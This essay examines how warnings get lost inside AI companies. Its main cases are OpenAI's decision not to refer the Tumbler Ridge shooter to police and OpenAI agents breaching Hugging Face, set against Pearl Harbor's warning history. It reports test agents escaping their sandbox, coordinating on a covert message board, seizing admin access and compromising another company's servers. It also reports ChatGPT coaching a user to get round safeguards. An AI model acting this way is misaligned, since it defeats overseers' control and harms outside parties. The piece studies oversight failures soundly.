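# How AI companies lose warnings during escalation, and what intelligence failures teach about keeping them

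## How a flag travels through an AI company

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public use software to scan conversations for signs that someone may be planning violence, running a fraud or building a weapon. When the software finds such signs, it puts a flag on the account or conversation to mark possible danger. Employees read some of the flagged material and decide what to do, sometimes after escalating it, which means passing it to a colleague with more expertise or authority. Most of the people flagged, as far as anyone can tell, will never hurt anybody, but a few will. If the company had information pointing to the harm and did not act on it in time, the case is a warning failure.

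The study of warning failure grew out of official inquiries. The United States government investigated Japan's December 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor several times, ending with a joint committee of Congress that sat in 1945 and 1946 and published dozens of volumes of hearings. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, used that record to write *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She argued that officials had plenty of true warnings but could not pick them out from everything else. Later inquiries gave scholars similar material, including Israel's Agranat Commission, set up after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, and the 9/11 Commission in the United States, which reported in 2004. But governments set up inquiries after disasters and hardly ever after false alarms, so this literature covers far more warnings that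 officials wrongly ignored than warnings they were right to ignore.

### Who does the watching

A technology company's trust and safety team detects, reviews and acts on harmful use of its products. At Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, this team is called Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and it both writes and enforces the usage rules.

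A security team instead works to keep intruders out of the company's computers and away from its users' data. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, describes adversaries ranging from organised criminal groups to state intelligence services.

Model-safety staff watch the AI systems themselves, because a model working as an agent, browsing the web or running code on its own, can do harm that no user asked for. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, an Associated Press story on Global News from September 2026, describes OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways.

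In practice these categories overlap. When an AI agent breaks into somebody's server, the first sign may be an ordinary security alert, and the people who can recognise an intrusion may not be able to recognise a misbehaving model. Of the two cases in the next section, the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada involved a flag on a user, and the Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's own models.

### The path at OpenAI

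On 28 April 2026 the company described the route in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

Software screens content first. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless), reasoning models that can analyze a conversation at more length, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The software has to check more than single messages, because a message that seems harmless alone can seem worrying in a long conversation or across several. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, also lists user reports and notices from outsiders as sources of flags.

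Trained reviewers then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people for this because automated systems may pick up a sign of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer assesses separately whether the user broke the company's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. The reviewer can also send the case up for more detailed human review, or can dismiss or "deprioritize" it as low risk. Unlike a dismissed flag, a deprioritised one may sit low in a queue until it is stale, without anyone having made a decision about it.

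OpenAI sends a limited subset of cases, those that show "indicators of potentially serious, real-world harm", to a deeper investigation. Staff assess the overall level of risk using structured criteria, a fixed set of factors that they apply to every case, so that the result depends less on who is on shift. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI did not publish the criteria.

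The three main outcomes are dismissal, a ban and a referral to the police. Dismissal or a ban can come as early as the first human review. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones, and the user can appeal it. In a referral, the company reports the user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI says it does this when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a standard that a later section examines. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between OpenAI and the user. A ban only withdraws the person's access to the product. It does nothing about what the person may do next, and the company loses its best view of what he or she is thinking.

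Referrals are rare. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post of 30 October reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Stuckey put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week in November 2025. If the audience was still about that size, OpenAI made roughly one referral in the quarter for every four million weekly users. Outsiders cannot judge whether that is too few or too many because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular metrics.

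Referrals also differ from the more familiar case in which the police approach the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The officials who made those requests already suspected something, whereas a company making a referral may be the only body that does.

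OpenAI's published escalation path was shorter in October 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described software that flagged users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and a human reviewer who could go to the police after finding an imminent threat. The April 2026 version also describes the separate investigation against structured criteria. OpenAI may have added that stage in between, or may only have begun to describe it.

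### How Anthropic's account differs

Anthropic published a comparable description in August 2025. The company also combines classifiers with human review, and its classifiers are versions of Claude, prompted or trained to spot particular violations during a conversation. One difference is that Anthropic's system can intervene in the model's response. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, for instance, the system can give the model extra instructions so that it responds differently. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from responding at all. Anthropic can also act against the account, with measures ranging from a warning to termination.

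Anthropic also describes using a technique it calls hierarchical summarisation to monitor possible cyber misuse and models that operate a computer. Software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across a whole account. This can expose an automated influence operation that would not be apparent from any single exchange. However, a judgement about a person may then rest on software-written summaries rather than on that person's own words.

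The August 2025 description contains no equivalent of OpenAI's investigation stage and doesn't mention the police, but Anthropic does report users. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and her statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, which reported them. This is a sheriff's office's account of a company's workflow, so it may well leave out steps. Anthropic's privacy policy permits the company to share data when it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. OpenAI's sentence about imminent and credible risk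 instead describes a practice, so an outsider can at least ask whether the company followed it.

The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's policies don't specify who makes the decision, how quickly, or at what threshold, or what happens to conversations below that threshold. Much of this also applies to OpenAI, whose April post describes more stages but names no role with the authority to make a referral and sets no time limit for any step.

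### Three kinds of warning failure

Information about a coming harm can stop at different places inside an organisation, and the remedy depends on where it stopped.

In a failure to detect, the company's records contain evidence of the danger, but neither software nor staff flag it. (If a user plans an attack without using the chatbot, the company has no evidence and so no warning to lose.) In a failure to pass on, somebody sees the danger, but the warning reaches a person able to act too late, in too weak a form, or not at all. In a failure to act, a clear warning arrives in time, but the person with authority decides not to act or takes a step that does not address the danger.

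Outsiders often cannot tell these apart. Brinsa, drawing on a police report obtained by The San Francisco Standard, describes a Claude user who said on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, nearly four days later. A spokesperson said the process had worked as intended, the man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. The account does not establish whether the company spent that time detecting the message, passing it on or deciding what to do.

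The remedies also conflict. A company can detect more dangers by making its software more sensitive, but this gives reviewers a longer queue, in which a true warning is easier to overlook. In Wohlstetter's terms, signal is information that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of similar-looking information that does not. A miss is a failure to act on a real danger, and a false alarm is action on a danger that was not real. How many false alarms a company must accept to avoid one miss depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that involve real danger.

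### Where a flag loses force

Discounting means giving a warning less weight than its evidence deserves, whether by reinterpreting it, summarising it, delaying it or closing it. A reviewer who dismisses a harmless joke has not discounted anything. Along the path just described there are six points at which discounting can happen:

1. First reading. A reviewer meets the flag as one item among many, most of which looked much the same and came to nothing.
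2. Interpretation. The reviewer has to decide what the words mean. Violent text may be fiction, research, anger or a plan, and whichever explanation the reviewer already favours will tend to absorb the details.
3. Relay. Each person who passes the case on selects and shortens.
4. Threshold. This is the level of evidence at which staff must or may take a given action. A worrying case that falls just below it can end up with the same treatment as an empty one.
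5. Decision. Someone needs the decision right, the formal authority to escalate, act on or close a warning. If colleagues think that person is wrong, they need a dissent channel, a protected route for taking a disagreement past their own managers.
6. Closure. A closing decision is a decision to take no further action on a flag. Unless somebody records the reasons, later evidence about the same user may arrive with nothing to attach itself to.

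A case can keep being passed along after it leaves the company. Rijo describes a referral in which OpenAI sent information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers, and the authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer, who denies that he is guilty, argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the investigators saw only one side of the conversation, and missing replies can make a case look stronger than it is as easily as they can make it look weaker.

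Hardly anyone complains when a reviewer closes a flag. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, a little over one in ten of those appealed. The bans include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, so the figures are weak evidence about dangerous people in particular. But appeals give a company a routine way to learn of some of its false alarms. When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the flagged user has no reason to appeal and usually doesn't know the flag existed, so the company learns of the mistake only when something happens, if at all.

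### How a company differs from an intelligence agency

Most of what scholars know about warning comes from armies and intelligence services, and two differences affect how far it carries over.

An AI company sells the product it polices, which gives it a commercial reason to report too little. A naval intelligence officer in 1941 had no commercial stake in whether Japanese carriers were moving, but a reviewer at an AI company works for a firm that earns its money from people using the chatbot freely. A model-safety engineer who reports that an agent has broken into a server may delay a launch. But a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity also has a reason to report too much. The figures above don't show which pressure is stronger.

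The other difference is that most of the people an AI company examines are its customers. Intelligence agencies mainly study foreign states and armed groups, to whom they owe no service. OpenAI says "we assume the best of our users", and it has made those users promises. In November 2025 Stuckey set out a plan to encrypt conversations so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks would reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". This would protect the many people who tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. It would also mean that few employees see any given warning, and only if the software picked it out. Anthropic's reviewers had to decide what the Florida woman's messages meant before anybody had asked her. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary".

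## Two cases in which OpenAI had the warning

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She wounded about 25 others. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police.

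In both cases, OpenAI had information pointing to the harm early enough to act on it. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, in July 2026. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times in the previous seven weeks.

### What OpenAI confirms about the Tumbler Ridge account

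The strongest evidence about June 2025 is a letter that OpenAI sent to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February 2026, two days after he and three other ministers had met the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in the letter that an automated system had detected the account and passed the case to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the policies and closed the account. It did not refer her to the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

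The Wall Street Journal first reported the debate inside OpenAI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its story. According to that story, Van Rootselaar described gun-violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what she had written. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

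Mother Jones (2026) also attributes the decision to company leaders, and reports that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events. But *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on the same Journal story, says the dozen employees themselves decided not to call. The second-hand accounts don't settle whether the employees decided against a referral or their managers rejected it, which would be different problems.

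The public has not yet seen the messages that the staff were arguing about. Mother Jones published two articles on them in the autumn of 2026, the later one quoting several unnamed sources. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the articles reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical, and that on another occasion it praised an ammunition device she had made. The dates of these exchanges matter because staff who reviewed the account in June 2025 could read only what was in it by then. If she was already labelling her scenarios as fiction, the messages were harder to interpret than the later headlines suggest.

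After OpenAI closed her account, she opened another and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system meant to recognise banned users who return, but O'Leary conceded that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Until it found the second account, OpenAI did not know that both belonged to the same person, so nothing she wrote in the second could prompt anyone to look again at the first.

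O'Leary also told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible some months before she wrote, and that under the new criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. Her statement suggests that the company did not lack information in June 2025. But this was easy to write once the outcome was known, and OpenAI was under pressure to write it. After the February meeting, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, Canada's justice minister said that the government would make changes itself if the company's were not "forthcoming very quickly".

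In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in a letter that a local newspaper published. He said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI still maintains that the account did not meet the threshold that applied when its staff reviewed it.

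### Who turned the referral down

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On 2 September 2026, people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. These added an allegation about how the company had reached its decision.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes what the plaintiffs allege. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team read the flagged conversations, judged that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators. The global affairs team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, and its head is Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist.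 One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or somebody in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but cannot yet prove it from direct knowledge. The plaintiffs have not named Lehane as a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He told Bond it was "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision", and also false that the investigators report to Lehane. He denied that politics or public relations had played any part. He said that the investigations team and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for reporting to the police.

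Kwon's denial covers Lehane's role and the company's motives, but in the statement Bond quotes, he does not dispute that investigators recommended a referral or say who refused it. His account also has the investigators answering to an executive whose job is strategy, so a critic could object to that arrangement without proving anything about Lehane. This criticism is much milder than the plaintiffs', but it rests on a fact that Kwon himself supplied.

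The allegations vary. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports a claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If two people in a group of a dozen were worried, that would be consistent with an honest disagreement among colleagues who had read the same messages. If the whole investigations team recommended a referral and a public relations department stopped it, then people with less expertise overrode people with more, for reasons unrelated to the danger. The Journal's reporting supports the claims that there was a serious disagreement and that management refused the referral. So far, only the plaintiffs' allegation supports the claim that public relations stopped it, and a named executive denies this.

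### British Columbia's lawsuit and the sealed records

The province joined the litigation after talks failed. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the September complaints on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable.

British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that the province alleges the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and company leadership refused. No court had tested these allegations when the province filed. The province also took some of its material from the press. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the filing cites the Wall Street Journal along with whistleblowers. The whistleblowers may provide new evidence,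 but the material repeated from the Journal adds no independent support.

British Columbia wants to recover its costs, including the cost of a new school, and wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but nobody can know, because the call would have come eight months before the shooting and the police would have needed grounds to do something with a lasting effect. OpenAI was also not the only company with something to see. The Decoder reports that Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes motions filed in September, in which OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British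 Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The argument was about where to hold the trial, but it also implies that other institutions may have had chances to prevent the attack. None of this makes OpenAI's decision of June 2025 any better, because a company can fail to act on a warning even if acting would not have been enough.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. According to McIntyre, the company denies having any duty to warn the police of impending violence and argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued in October that OpenAI owed a duty like the one California places on psychotherapists, who must protect people their patients threaten. He said ChatGPT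 had played something like a therapist's role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

The latest ruling, on 3 December, was on whether the chat logs should stay sealed, as OpenAI and Altman wanted. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that they had not shown compelling reasons for sealing, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives, for which the two sides must work out a narrower proposal. She did not decide whether OpenAI owed anybody a warning.

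The logs should show what the reviewers could see in June 2025 and how closely the text resembled a plan. Internal messages and minutes could show what the logs will not, including which employees argued for what and who made the final decision, but OpenAI is resisting at least one demand for documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the provincial government, ordered the company to produce some for an investigation into the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

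### Three warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and relied on an isolated computing environment to keep the agents off the internet.

Almost everything known about the early warnings comes from a technical report on what went wrong, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of them, published their own analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), so their analysis covers the attack but not the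 warnings before it. For May, June and the first days of July, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it did. That account contains several admissions that reflect badly on OpenAI, which is some reason to believe those parts.

The agents had access to a shared store of software packages inside OpenAI's research environment. In May some of them began leaving notes there asking other agents for files they needed, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet when they were not supposed to. Around the same time, OpenAI writes, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team, and in its account of that day it does not say whether the team told anyone or whether anyone it told thought the matter urgent.

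A month later, on 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research environment was scanning the network. Staff investigated and largely understood what was happening. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

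That advice looks bad now, though the people who gave it probably knew less than readers of the report do. Agents had taken administrator-level control of the store the day before, but according to OpenAI, responders didn't find evidence of this until July. The test was also supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about a network scan may have seemed much less startling. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call staff's advice, so this account of their thinking is a guess.

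Late on 4 July the store stopped working because the agents had overloaded it, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody or something had gained an administrator's powers. They took the store offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they closed the weaknesses they knew about, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker.

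This was a competent response to a broken and compromised server. But the responders of 27 June had already identified the message board, and eight days later, OpenAI writes, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communications "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Either the June findings had not reached those leaders, or they had arrived in a form that did not show why they mattered. The leaders were dealing with a security hole without knowing that a population of agents had also spent weeks sharing what they learned about getting round the controls.

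OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### The intrusion and its discovery

The repairs held for about a day of testing. On 8 July agents reached the public internet again and set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, these agents ran on an unreleased research model it had trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. This makes delay worse than it was in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the company may keep training a model in the conditions that an unheeded warning was about, and so strengthen the behaviour.

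Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

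Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. At about noon Universal Time on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the software store. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them, and had come across OpenAI's server name in its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

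### OpenAI's verdict and its reforms

"With the benefit of hindsight," OpenAI wrote, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said more bluntly that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Both descriptions fit the published facts, though OpenAI's leaves unclear whether anyone should have known better at the time. That is hard to judge for 26 May and 5 July. On 27 June, however, someone advised letting the run go on although staff knew that agents were using the software store to move through the network, so questioning that advice depends less on hindsight.

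OpenAI's diagnosis was that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour may take specialists from several teams. This fits the sequence of events, in which staff encountered the same underlying problem first as odd behaviour by an agent, then as a network scan, and then as a server failure.

In one group of reforms, OpenAI has extended the monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning and checks their actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when the software finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and if those people cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The default after such an alert is now to pause, whereas on 27 June the run continued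 because nobody thought there was a strong enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI says that this monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but people at OpenAI had already investigated one relevant alert two weeks before the breach and another six days before. An extra page would have helped mainly if the people who received it had behaved differently from their colleagues in June, so the pause rule is probably worth more than the extra detection. However, the rule will interrupt somebody's research whenever staff cannot quickly explain a false alarm. If this happens often, researchers and responders will both be tempted to accept weaker explanations as conclusive.

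The other group concerns what happens after somebody notices something. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will:

- define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity;
- cover concerns that employees notice as well as those that software detects;
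- specify which teams must take part in a response;
- clarify who has the authority to pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

If such rules had been in force and staff had followed them, escalating the internal team's observation in May would have been mandatory, and someone with clear authority would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. But OpenAI described most of these rules in the future tense, and said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals.

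### California's allegations

In November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, over the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations on information and belief. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources, and it blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details.

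In its own report, OpenAI comes close to conceding that it missed signs. Nothing in the company's published account establishes that it ignored them, which would mean that somebody understood the danger and carried on anyway. The on-call advice of 27 June comes closest, but only internal records or testimony could show whether it reflected pressure to keep testing, a misreading of the risk or routine.

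The state also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, however, Hugging Face had already announced an incident without knowing who was behind it when OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the internal investigation. The two companies made the connection together the next day. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about a week later.

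### Where each warning stopped

Software flagged the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers read it, and some of them saw it as a possible sign of real violence and argued for telling the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to read. But about a dozen people discussed this case, so it was not overlooked, whatever the workload was in June 2025. On the path described in the previous section, the warning stopped at the threshold and the decision, so this was mainly a failure to act. More sensitive software would not have changed the outcome of that discussion, but it might have helped later, when OpenAI failed to detect that the person it had banned was back with a second account.

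The Hugging Face warnings stopped much earlier, in the handoff between people. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May, on-call staff learned of the message board and the movement through the network in June, and incident responders found a compromised server in July. Each group dealt with, or at least looked at, its own finding. Nobody with authority over the tests combined these findings before 7 July. By then, the combined findings would have given them good reason to doubt that repairing one server would be enough. Changing the threshold for a single alert would not have fixed this, because no single alert contained all of this information.

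The reviewers in June 2025 also had a reason to hesitate that the on-call engineers a year later did not. If OpenAI had reported Van Rootselaar to the RCMP and she had been a teenager writing violent fiction, the police might have gone to the home of someone who had done nothing wrong. If it had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and there had been no danger, it would have lost only some days of testing.

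## Why a true warning looks ordinary when it arrives

The OpenAI staff who read the Tumbler Ridge account could not know which violent conversations would end in murder. American officers were in much the same position before 7 December 1941, when Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed more than 2,400 people. In the ten weeks before the attack, several officers handled information that now looks like a plain warning, but each had a fairly sensible reason to take it for something else.

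### Four warnings in 1941

On 24 September Japan's foreign ministry asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. It also wanted to know when two or more ships were tied up at the same wharf. American codebreakers intercepted the request, and the Army translated it on 9 October. A grid of ships at anchor would help a bomber pilot, and after the attack people called this the "bomb plot" message. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who ran the Far Eastern section of Army intelligence, thought at the time that the Japanese were taking an unusual interest in the port. Others thought the consulate was trying to shorten its cables, that Tokyo was being thorough, or that somebody was planning sabotage. Japanese consulates were also sending ship reports from other ports. Washington did not pass the message on to either commander in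 Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet or General Walter Short of the Army.

Both commanders received the warning of 27 November. The Navy opened its message to Kimmel by telling him to treat it as "a war warning" and to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days (Chief of Naval Operations, *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). But it listed the likely targets as the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo, all thousands of miles west of Hawaii. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Captain Edwin Layton, paraphrased the message for Short and testified that another officer delivered it (*The War Warning of November 27th*). The War Department also sent Short its own message, telling him that hostile action was possible at any moment and that he should take the measures he thought necessary without alarming civilians.

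Short ordered the lowest of his three levels of alert, which covered only sabotage. His men parked their aircraft close together so that a few guards could watch them, which also made them easy to bomb. He reported to Washington that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and nobody there told him that he had misunderstood. In February, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had written to him that "the real perils" were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine. The Army board that investigated the disaster in 1944 quotes that letter in *Critical Period*, next to Marshall's testimony that, as far as he could recall, he and his colleagues had not anticipated an attack on Hawaii. Short had prepared only for sabotage, and by late November his superiors do not seem to have had a surprise raid much in mind either.

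The third warning came from the destroyer USS Ward, which was patrolling the harbour entrance on 7 December. At about 6:45 a.m. its crew fired on a small submarine and dropped depth charges on it, and the captain radioed a report a few minutes later. The report took roughly forty minutes to reach Kimmel. Officers along the way asked for confirmation, and Kimmel also decided to wait for it, because the fleet had received many submarine reports in the preceding months that had come to nothing. The captain had reported firing on a submarine, which was stronger evidence than a suspicious shape in the water, but to officers ashore it sounded like the earlier reports. In 2002 researchers found the submarine's wreck with a shell hole in it.

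Army radar produced the last warning. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, two privates at the Opana station picked up a large group of aircraft 137 miles north of Oahu at 7:02. They telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where most of the staff had just left for breakfast. The officer who remained, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot on his second day of training there. He told the Roberts Commission, in *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, that he had seen the plotting board in use only once before, and that the marks on it that morning "looked to me like the usual thing". On his way to work he had heard a radio station broadcasting in the middle of the night and suspected that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. So when the operators reported a large number of aircraft, he thought for a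 moment and said, "Well, don't worry about it."

Tyler had guessed correctly that a flight of B-17s was due that day. The National Archives confirms this, and the flight arrived in the middle of the attack. He could not tell one group of aircraft from another because the centre did not yet have anyone to identify them. Thurston Clarke, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, adds that the Army had not set up approach lanes to separate friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Clarke also writes that the Army's fighters were on four hours' notice. Tyler estimated that the call came at about 7:20, half an hour before the first bombs. Even if he had understood the warning perfectly, he could hardly have got the fighters armed and into the air in time, though the ships' crews might have been at their guns.

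### Wohlstetter's argument and Kahn's objection

In all four cases the recipient had an ordinary explanation, of a kind that had usually been correct. Wohlstetter (1962) built her account of the disaster in *Pearl Harbor* on this point. She reconstructed the evidence American officials had before the attack, when nothing marked which items mattered. They had a great deal of evidence that Japan was about to move, but much of it pointed south towards Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, or north towards Siberia. Different agencies held different pieces, and officials limited who could see some of them because they feared that Japan would change its codes if too many people learned that Americans could read them. She argued that the danger looks clear today because we know what happened and can therefore pick out the evidence that mattered.

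In the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem "a poverty of expectations", meaning "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely." The joint committee of Congress had reached a similar conclusion in 1946. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes the committee's finding that, with greater imagination, someone "should have concluded that Pearl Harbor was a likely point of Japanese attack."

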